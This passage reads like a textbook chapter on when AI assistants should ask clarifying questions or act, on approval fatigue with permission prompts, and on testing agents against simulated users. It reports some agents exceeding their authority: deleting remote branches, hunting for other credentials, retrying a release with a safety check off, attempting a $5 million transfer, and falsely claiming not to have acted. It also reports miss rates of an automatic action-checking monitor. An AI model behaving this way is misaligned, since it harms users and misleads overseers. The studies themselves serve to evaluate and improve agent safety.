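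The team can test how hard the formula pushes in the same way, but the test takes a lot of negotiations. It would need about 3,500 with each of the two desk sellers to have an 80% chance of detecting the 60-cent difference between them at the usual 5% significance level. Freight brokers negotiate thousands of rates a day, so they could run it within days. Someone selling a single desk has to rely on whatever setting the agent's developer chose.

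## Deciding when an assistant asks and when it acts

Users seldom give an assistant a complete and accurate instruction. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, followed three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or a place (45% of the 176), followed by a precise term (37%) and what the person wanted from the answer (33%).

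Users can be hard to read in other ways too. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the user does | Example | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a vague request | "Tidy up my photos" | Ask whether that includes deleting any |
| Contradicts themselves | Asks for the cheapest fare and a full refund option, which no ticket combines | Point out the conflict and ask which matters more |
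| Makes a mistake | Asks for a repair to a file that works correctly | Show the evidence before changing the file |
| Changes their mind | Wants slides when the report is half written | Stop, keep the finished work and check what still applies |
| Gets frustrated | Types "just make it work" after three failed attempts | Ask less, but take only steps that it can undo |
| Goes silent | Leaves a question unanswered for an hour | Continue with work that does not depend on the answer |

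### When a question is worth the interruption

A *clarifying question* is one that an assistant asks to find out what the user wants before it acts. The assistant should ask when the loss it can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of interrupting:

chance of misreading × loss from a misreading > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant has a 20% chance of misreading a request, a misreading would waste 30 minutes, and a question would take 2 minutes of the user's time. Asking would save 6 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If a misreading would waste only 5 minutes, asking would save 1 minute on average, which is less than the question takes. In that case, it is better to act on the most likely reading and state the assumption so that the user can correct it.

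If a question takes two minutes and a misreading would waste 30, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above 6.7%. The threshold is 40% if a misreading would waste 5 minutes, and about 0.4% if it would waste a whole working day.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language-model agents in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives and did not need a confidence threshold set for each task.

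The simple rule assumes that the user's answer resolves the assistant's uncertainty. If users can answer only a third of the assistant's questions, asking in the first example saves an average of 2 minutes but also takes 2 minutes, so it has no net benefit.

The benefit of asking also depends on timing. If the assistant has misread the request and asks 20 minutes into a 30-minute job, those 20 minutes are already wasted, and the question can save only the last 10. With a 20% chance of misreading, the question saves 2 minutes on average, which only matches the 2 minutes it takes. Asking early is therefore usually better, although some problems appear only after work has started.

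The assistant may be able to find the answer without asking the user. For example, a coding assistant can check a project's files to see which language version it uses. Avoiding unnecessary questions matters more when one person supervises several agents, because a question from one takes attention that the others may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this case, in which an agent can search for the missing information first or continue other work while it waits for a reply.

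An assistant can also make its mistakes easier to undo. Suppose it has to delete some old files, there is a 20% chance it will choose the wrong ones, and recreating them would take 30 minutes. It could instead spend half a minute moving the files to a temporary folder, from which the user could restore them in 2 minutes. This would take an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.9 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking.

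*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an agent called REVOIR that compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. It therefore asks more readily when the action can't be undone. It also values a question by how much the answer would improve its action. Many other methods choose the question that most reduces the agent's uncertainty, which can lead an agent to ask about a preference that wouldn't change what it does. REVOIR completed more tasks than the alternatives and asked fewer questions.

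All these methods need an estimate of the chance of misreading the request, and an agent's general confidence is a poor substitute. An agent may be unsure because the task is difficult or because the request is unclear, and only an unclear request calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents rate both their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seemed at each step. The agents asked the user a question when the incompleteness rating passed a threshold.

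Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The score combined how many incomplete requests the agents caught with how many of their questions were justified. On household tasks, the score was 73% higher on average than when agents reported a single confidence number. But Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident. An assistant that puts the chance of a misreading at 5% when it is really 20% will expect a question to save only 1.5 minutes in the first example, so it won't ask.

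### Who sets the threshold

Two users can agree on every number in the calculation and still want different behaviour. Suppose answering a question takes two minutes, and acting without asking carries a 1% chance of a misreading that would waste 150 minutes. The average loss from acting is 1.5 minutes, so under the rule the assistant should act. But a user who counts such a large loss at twice its size would treat that average as 3 minutes and prefer to be asked.

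*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research group Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, discusses whose attitude to risk an agent should follow. It describes three views that the philosopher Thoma distinguishes. An agent could defer to its user's attitude, follow a fixed external standard, or adopt any attitude within reasonable limits. The report suggests that deference suits an agent that represents its user, such as one that sends emails in the user's name. For an agent more like an off-the-shelf tool, developers could set the attitude or restrict the user's choice.

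Deferring to the user makes most sense when only the user will bear the loss. Someone may accept a 5% chance of losing their own draft, but they can't accept it on behalf of coworkers whose files are on the same server. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly think it would be unacceptable for an automated car to copy a reckless owner's attitude to risk.

An agent that defers to the user's attitude to risk must also find out what that attitude is. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments in which 56–81% of people were averse to risk, which suggests asking more often than the simple rule does, but they warn that hypothetical choices do not predict real ones. The user's approvals are also hard to interpret, because someone who approves every action may be comfortable with the risk or may have stopped reading.

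OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave, gives general guidance on when to ask. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, it says the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists a guideline that models should also state their assumptions.

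Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more specific about what counts as permission. It describes a mode in which a second model checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, before they run. The second model treats anything the assistant chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of branches (separate lines of work on the code). "Can we fix this?" is a question, so it does not authorise a change. Neither company's rules include a numerical threshold for when to ask, so how often a model asks depends largely on its training.

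### Agents that ask too little

In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents recognise requests they should question. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document. In the altered task, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

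An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%. The table shows results for three of the models and the average for all 17.

| Model | Completed the task when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
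| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Every model except Opus 4.7 was better at acting than at holding back. They did worst when evidence conflicted (28% of pairs right) and when the instructions contradicted themselves (33%). They did best when they lacked a tool the task required (67%).

The models took little account of how much harm a mistake would do. When the task was to change something, for example by deleting a file or sending an email, they held back in 58.5% of the cases where they should have, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to provide information. Under the ask-or-act rule, the first figure should be clearly higher, because wrongly deleting a file usually does more harm than giving a wrong answer.

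Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it had not. That is worse than an ordinary mistake because the user has no reason to look for the damage.

The best model depends on how common unclear requests are. Suppose 5 in 100 requests are unclear enough to need a question. At the rates in the table, Opus 4.7 would fail about 22 clear requests and act wrongly on 1 unclear one. Gemini 3 Flash would fail about 8 clear requests and act wrongly on 3 unclear ones. Opus's caution would be worthwhile only if a wrong action were at least eight times as bad as a failed task.

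Models released since Liu and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2026 may do better, but more capable models are not always better at holding back. In the test, newer Claude and Gemini models improved mostly by holding back more often, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

Research agents also ask too little. Wen and colleagues gave three agents questions from three sets of research tasks, with details removed. When they removed the scope, precise terms and preferences together, the score for covering what the user needed fell by 26–65%. The citations supported the answers about as well as before, so users could receive a well-sourced answer to a question they hadn't meant to ask. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mainly about bleeding in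 the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Some of that loss was unavoidable, since no agent can reliably guess a detail that the user left out, but the agents could have asked for the missing details. When all three kinds of detail were missing, two of the agents asked in no more than 2% of runs, while GPT-5.4 asked in 13–18%. Their instructions included no warning that a question might be incomplete, and the public version of one agent cannot hold a conversation, which may explain part of the result.

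These results complicate the advice to act and state the assumption. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the most serious gaps, so stating the assumption may not have caused the extra loss. Also, nobody in the test could correct the assumption. A stated assumption is useful only if the user reads it and can easily correct it, so an assistant about to spend half an hour on a report should state its assumption before starting.

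### Training agents to ask useful questions

Asking more often does not help much if the questions are poor. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested this by removing information from software bug reports. A coding agent fixed 41.6% of 250 bugs with the full reports and 22.4% with the shortened ones. They then had a separate model question the user, whose answers came from the full report, before the agent started work.

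The agent fixed 35.6% of the faults when GPT-5 wrote the questions and 36.8% when a much smaller model called CLARITI wrote them, a difference of only three faults. But CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per fault, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 5.1. Its questions recovered three-quarters of the success that the agent had lost through missing information.

If each question takes the user 2 minutes, CLARITI's questions take 6 minutes per fault and raise the chance of a fix by 14.4 percentage points. Asking them is worthwhile if a failed fix would lose the user more than about 42 minutes. GPT-5's questions take 10.2 minutes and raise the chance by 13.2 points, so they are worthwhile only if a failed fix would lose the user more than 77 minutes.

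Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI with a reward that gave equal weight to four criteria for each question: the bug report did not already answer it, it was specific to the fault, the user could answer it, and it concerned information likely to help with the repair. For example, a user can share an error message but probably does not know the order in which the program's internal components run. About the error itself, CLARITI asked 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Information about the error seemed to help the agent most, although the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

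When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults, barely more than when it asked no questions. Even with the reward, only about 37% of its questions asked for something that the full report contained. Real users may know more or less than a report contains.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by how much the user's reply helps the model find the right answer:

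reward = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is about 1.4 before scaling. A fixed copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the reward does not drift as training changes the model. A second reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

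Prompting had worked badly before this training. One prompt made the model ask for clarification on every request. Another let the model decide, and it asked about 33% of ambiguous questions on financial tables and 41% of clear ones. The trained model, CIGAsk, asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

That is a large improvement, but only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, CIGAsk would ask for clarification on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so most of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

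*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward for customer-service tasks in shops and airlines. Across five agents, questions from a model trained with this reward raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task on average. In a separate comparison, an untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent did slightly worse than with no questions. Training the model to ask questions that another model judged to be good lowered the success rate further, from 15.4% to 13.2%, which suggests that a question can sound sensible without revealing anything useful.

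The users in these tests were programs, which don't lose patience when an agent asks many questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) does at least measure how quickly agents get their answers. It compared 11 coding agents on 2,250 ambiguous tasks. GPT-5-Coder took an average of 1.5 turns to obtain each missing detail, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4.

### Actions nobody requested

An assistant that interprets its instructions too broadly can do more harm than wasting the user's time. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents and has published examples adapted from it. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting branches from the remote copy of the code, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. One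 agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials without asking. When a safety check failed during a software release, another agent retried the release with the check switched off.

Anthropic attributes this kind of behaviour to overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve of. It separately lists honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for one used only in tests.

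The checking model in Claude Code is meant to block these actions. In testing, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Because the test included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning overwriting the project's history. The check therefore had the same difficulty with vague requests as the assistant.

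Blocking an action causes little disruption, because the assistant usually finds a safer way to continue. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic acknowledges that this approach may be less safe than having a user carefully review every action, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of important systems.

### How users adapt to permission prompts

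The most conservative approach is for the assistant to show a *permission prompt* before every action, asking the user to approve that specific action. Nothing then happens without the user's consent, as long as users read the prompts, but they learn to stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

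Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, but a fall that large fits *approval fatigue*. Fatigue cannot fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. A command can be hard to judge from its text alone, and showing fewer prompts would not solve that.

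The testers caught only 6 commands that the automatic check had missed. Requiring human approval of every action as well as the check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The other 110 commands that the check missed would still have got through. People might do better if they reviewed only a few difficult actions and the automatic check handled the routine ones, but the experiment did not test this.

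Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default, which it did for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful if they had been. An independent test found that the automatic check missed more dangerous actions when the user's request was ambiguous. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the check still missed 11%.

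Data from real use also favour the automatic check, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

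Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. But many users also try to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An assistant that asks before every action can therefore lead users to turn off the prompts entirely.

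Users respond differently to a plan for the whole task than to a single command, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Plans are usually easier to understand than commands, and users see fewer plans. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. Still, the high rejection rate suggests that they read plans and have opinions about them, so a plan is a good place for an assistant to ask questions.

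*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Cosmic, a software company, interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

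Growing trust may be only part of the reason. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted automatic approval all along and only later found the setting. People with hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to object, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer supervision.

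Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that people most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context it lacked (32% of interruptions). Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request. On the most complex tasks, it asked a question in 16.4% of turns, more than twice as often as people interrupted it. If users keep interrupting to supply the same kind of context, the assistant should ask for it at the start, before a misreading wastes any work.

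## Testing an agent against simulated people

Developers rarely have enough real people to test an agent properly. Running ten versions of an assistant three times on each of 165 tasks takes 4,950 conversations, or more than 800 hours at ten minutes each, and training can take far more. So developers often use a *user simulator*, a program (usually a language model) that plays the user. Most of the tests of clarifying questions used one.

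Many tests of customer-service agents build on *τ-bench* (2024). A simulated customer receives a goal, such as changing a flight, and the agent receives a database and the company's rules. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the information they asked for. *τ-bench* reports that the simulated customer could be too trusting. In one conversation, the customer accepted a recommended lamp without checking its features. An agent that meets only customers like this one gets no practice with vague, mistaken or hostile people, and its score is little evidence of how it would treat them.

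### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 people play the customer in this test. The people and 31 language-model simulators worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much the groups differed from one another.

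They compared people and simulators on four dimensions of behaviour.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and when | UserLM-8B gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with people's 2.6 |
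| Clarification | Questions and signs of uncertainty | GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of messages, people in 7.3% |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, people in 8.4% |

For each feature, they calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller value / (simulator's value + people's value)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 48. The overall index, from 0 to 100, averages six scores. Four cover the dimensions of behaviour, and the other two measure how closely the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the agent matched those with real people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing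 users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Simulated users tended to give complete information at once. In one task, the user wanted to return an air purifier. The human user typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns to finish. The user simulated by GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it had no order number, and finished in three turns.

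Simulated users also rarely pushed back. When the agent found the wrong booking, one person kept repeating "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised and suggested something else. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the others because the researchers counted certain words and phrases in all messages, including those that did not follow an error.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Its success rate was lower than with people for all four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following complex instructions, so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

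The simulators' ratings were also too generous overall. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, although it was slightly too strict about whether the agent had completed the task. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful. Customers can't see the database, so some may have missed a mistake, but the 63.6% figure clearly doesn't measure how many were satisfied.

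All the participants lived in the United States and were playing a role, so none of them had a real flight to lose. The researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which a participant had played the role badly. This may have removed some of the most erratic people, in which case real customers could be even less orderly than the participants.

Telling the model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But it sounded unsure twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

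### Comparing success rates by difficulty

Average success rates can hide errors that cancel out. The index therefore includes a calibration measure adapted from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*. It groups tasks by difficulty and adds up the differences between simulated and human results:

gap = sum over groups of (share of tasks × |simulated success − human success|)

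Suppose a test has 100 easy tasks, on which the agent succeeds 90% of the time with simulated users and 80% with people. On 65 hard tasks, the figures are 50% and 35%. The gap is (100/165 × 0.10) + (65/165 × 0.15), or about 0.12. In this case, the gap also shows in the overall averages, which are 74% and 62%.

Now suppose the two figures for the hard tasks are swapped, 35% with simulated users and 50% with people. The gap is still 0.12, but both averages are 68%, so a developer who compared only the averages would think the simulator was accurate.

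Seshadri and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o with people in the United States and found that tests with simulated users had underestimated its success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Chance may explain part of these differences, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to score them. If the agent failed a task five times through bad luck, it would probably do better in a sixth run.

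In the Carnegie Mellon study, the gap between two groups of people was 0.081. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that figure, but its overall index was only 60.3 because it behaved so unlike people. A simulator can therefore reproduce an agent's success rates without reproducing the conversations that led to them.

An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same but switched the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated users represented speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration gaps of 0.12 and 0.20. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6%), a difference that tests with a standard simulator would not have revealed.

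### Variety among simulated users

A simulator can imitate one kind of user well and still miss most of the others. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and gave feedback. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them.

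On this measure, zero means no difference. Real users scored 0.028 on coding compared with other real users who had similar goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator, scored 0.246. The gap was wider for writing, where Gemini scored 0.466 and real users 0.020. In the coding conversations, Gemini rarely produced the terse, businesslike commands that many real users give, and it added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that they seldom write.

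Combining different simulators brought the results closer to those of real users. Picking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each conversation lowered the score to 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing. Pairing two models that behaved alike did not help. The improvement was small, and the coding score was still about eight times the score for real users.

Simulated users may object as often as people do but at different moments. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) examined what users wrote after an assistant challenged or endorsed their opinion. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of replies to a challenge and 8.2% of replies to an endorsement, while one GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of replies in both cases. This simulator was also much more likely to dispute incorrect challenges (49%) than correct ones (21%), whereas the rates for real users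 were closer (24% and 19%). It would therefore correct an assistant's mistakes far more often than real users would. Three other simulators responded to challenges and endorsements much as people did, so developers need to check the one they use.

A simulated user can sound entirely natural and still approve broken work, so convincing language is not enough. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side. They picked out the real one over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but did no better than chance when a specially trained model did.

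Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing quality measures could detect that kind of fault. They gave simulated users ten faults, such as the wrong goal, missing requirements or a bias towards one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten, and their combined scores favoured simulated users instructed to approve broken work. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the others missed, which makes the result less impressive. Some of its measures also rated simulated users as more realistic when they stopped too early, because simulated users normally went on longer than real ones.

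### Simulated users who are difficult

Researchers have also designed simulated users to be uncooperative. In *ECom-Bench* (2025), an agent based on GPT-4o passed 58.3% of online-shopping support tasks when the simulated customer was calm, patient and clear. It passed 55.0% when the customer was only angry, 45.0% when the customer was only vague, and 40.0% when the customer was angry, impatient and vague. The researchers used only 20 tasks and chose ones where the customer's manner mattered, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

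*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated users who asked for unavailable services, wandered off the subject, lost patience or sent incomplete messages. A separate program ensured that each user eventually supplied everything the agent needed, so the task remained possible. Wandering off the subject reduced success the most, by 29.1% on average. Some agents also did worse with impatient users because they used too many of their limited steps apologising.

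The same researchers trained a small model to make travel and restaurant bookings, first with only cooperative simulated users and then with difficult ones included. The table shows its success rates.

| Simulated user in the test | Trained on cooperative users only | Training included difficult users |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
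| Wanders off the subject | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

A developer who tested the first version only on cooperative users would have seen a success rate above 90% and missed the failures with users who asked for unavailable services. Training with difficult users did not make the agent worse with cooperative ones. But the difficult users in the test came from the same simulator as the ones used in training, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real people.

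Simulators can also make mistakes that look like the agent's. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that impatient, incoherent or sceptical simulated users reduced agents' performance by 4–20% on average, though another version of the paper gives a range of 2–30%. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 28% of 872 conversations checked from this test, the simulated user had made an error serious enough to affect the task. Simulator errors may therefore account for some of the reported decline.

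Xie and colleagues also found that older types of difficult user behaviour had mixed effects on 2026 agents. One agent scored 10 points higher on airline tasks when users asked for unavailable services. They therefore developed a search for the behaviour that a particular agent handles worst. A language model reads conversations, looks for a weakness in the agent and rewrites the simulated user's instructions to expose it. Further checks reject instructions that change the user's goal or make the task impossible. The search repeats this process and tests the most damaging instructions on new tasks.

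This lowered the scores of an agent based on GPT-5.4 in all 12 settings, by between 5.8 and 33.7 percentage points. Across seven agents and four types of task, the median drop was 22.9 points. Many of the simulated users gave little information, revealed their requests one at a time or left the agent's wrong assumptions uncorrected, without being hostile. Human reviewers examined 150 of the failures and found a clear error by the agent in 143.

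The search looks for the worst case, so its results don't show how an agent would do with a typical difficult user. The results also depend on which model plays the user. On telecom tasks, the agent's score fell by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 played the difficult user, but by less than 5 points when either of two other models followed the same instructions.

### Simulated traffic

Simulated drivers can also be too orderly. In the merging task of Mohammad and colleagues, for example, the language model o3 left much longer gaps than people did, so a car tested against it would rarely encounter tight gaps.

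Developers can make simulated traffic realistic by adjusting the simulated drivers until they match recordings of human drivers interacting, for example in how often they yield and how hard they brake. They need to compare how the same driver behaves from one moment to the next as well as the averages, because an average yield rate of 73% can come from drivers who decide afresh each time or from a mix of drivers who always yield and drivers who never do. A car that tries twice to get in front of the same driver succeeds 93% of the time in the first case but only 73% in the second.

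The recordings are imperfect too. Smoothing the data can hide sudden braking, as in Waymo's dataset, and encounters between human drivers can't show whether people accept smaller gaps in front of an automated car.

Developers can train an agent without recordings through *self-play*, in which copies of the agent drive all the cars. This is inexpensive and can produce situations that no recording contains, but the copies share habits. If they all take turns at a narrow gap, the agent never learns to deal with a driver who won't. Agents trained this way in the game Overcooked had a similar problem and kept bumping into people. Adding drivers modelled on recordings, and some who break the rules, would make the practice more varied.

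Some behaviour is so rare that developers have to insert it into simulations. Arbabi and colleagues did this with their driver who suddenly closed the gap. If one driver in 1,000 behaves that way, a car would meet only about ten of them in 10,000 ordinary simulated merges. Suppose developers instead insert such a driver into 5,000 merges and the car crashes in 50. Its crash rate with these drivers is 1%, and multiplying by their frequency gives about one crash per 100,000 merges from this cause. Developers can estimate the 1% in simulation, provided the inserted driver moves as a real one would, but they have to observe real traffic to estimate the one in 1,000. If these drivers are three times as common as assumed, the crash rate from this cause is three times as high.

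### Which conclusions need people

Simulation is good for finding faults. If an agent deletes the wrong files after a vague request from a simulated user, the fault is real if a person could plausibly have made the same request. It also works for checking that a new version has not lost an ability and for roughly comparing many agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that people then complete a smaller set of tasks with the agents, covering every domain and both easy and hard cases, to see whether the ranking holds.

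Developers need to test an agent with real users to estimate how often it will succeed with them, how common each kind of departure is and whether users are satisfied. They also need to observe real users to learn how behaviour changes over months of using the agent, because a simulator adapts only in the ways its designers built into it.

Simulation can also mislead a team about which of the agent's settings matter. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with an experiment on 290 people in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*. The conversations included hiring negotiations and transactions in which the AI might conceal information. In the simulations, the user's personality influenced the outcome most, but with real people the AI's characteristics did. A team that tested a warmer negotiating agent only in simulation could wrongly conclude that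 warmth makes little difference.

### A test procedure

A team should first list the kinds of departure its agent may meet, then build at least one simulated person for each. The table gives an invented example for each of the five reasons people depart from a model.

| Reason | Simulated person | What to compare with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | A driver who doesn't react for two seconds | How long real drivers look away, and how they brake afterwards |
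| Unusual aims | A buyer who rejects any deal without delivery on Friday | How often one condition outweighs a good price |
| Different knowledge or beliefs | A programmer who blames the wrong file | Whether users give way when they see the evidence |
| Deliberate exploitation | A driver who cuts in more often each time the agent yields | Whether drivers do this more to the agent than to other people |
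| Change over time | A user who changes the goal halfway through | When users change their minds, and whether they mention it |

Records of real use can show how common each kind of simulated person should be. *UserSWE* (2026) simulates coding users who differ in how clearly they describe a problem, whether they suggest the right cause and how stubbornly they defend their suggestion. It sets the frequency of each type using real sessions.

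The next step is to check a sample of the simulated people against real ones. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes three checks for simulators built from recorded coding sessions. The simulated user should do what the real user did, it should still do so when someone rewords the messages, and the session should go better if the agent avoids an action that the real user objected to. The team should improve the simulator with one set of real conversations and check it with a different set.

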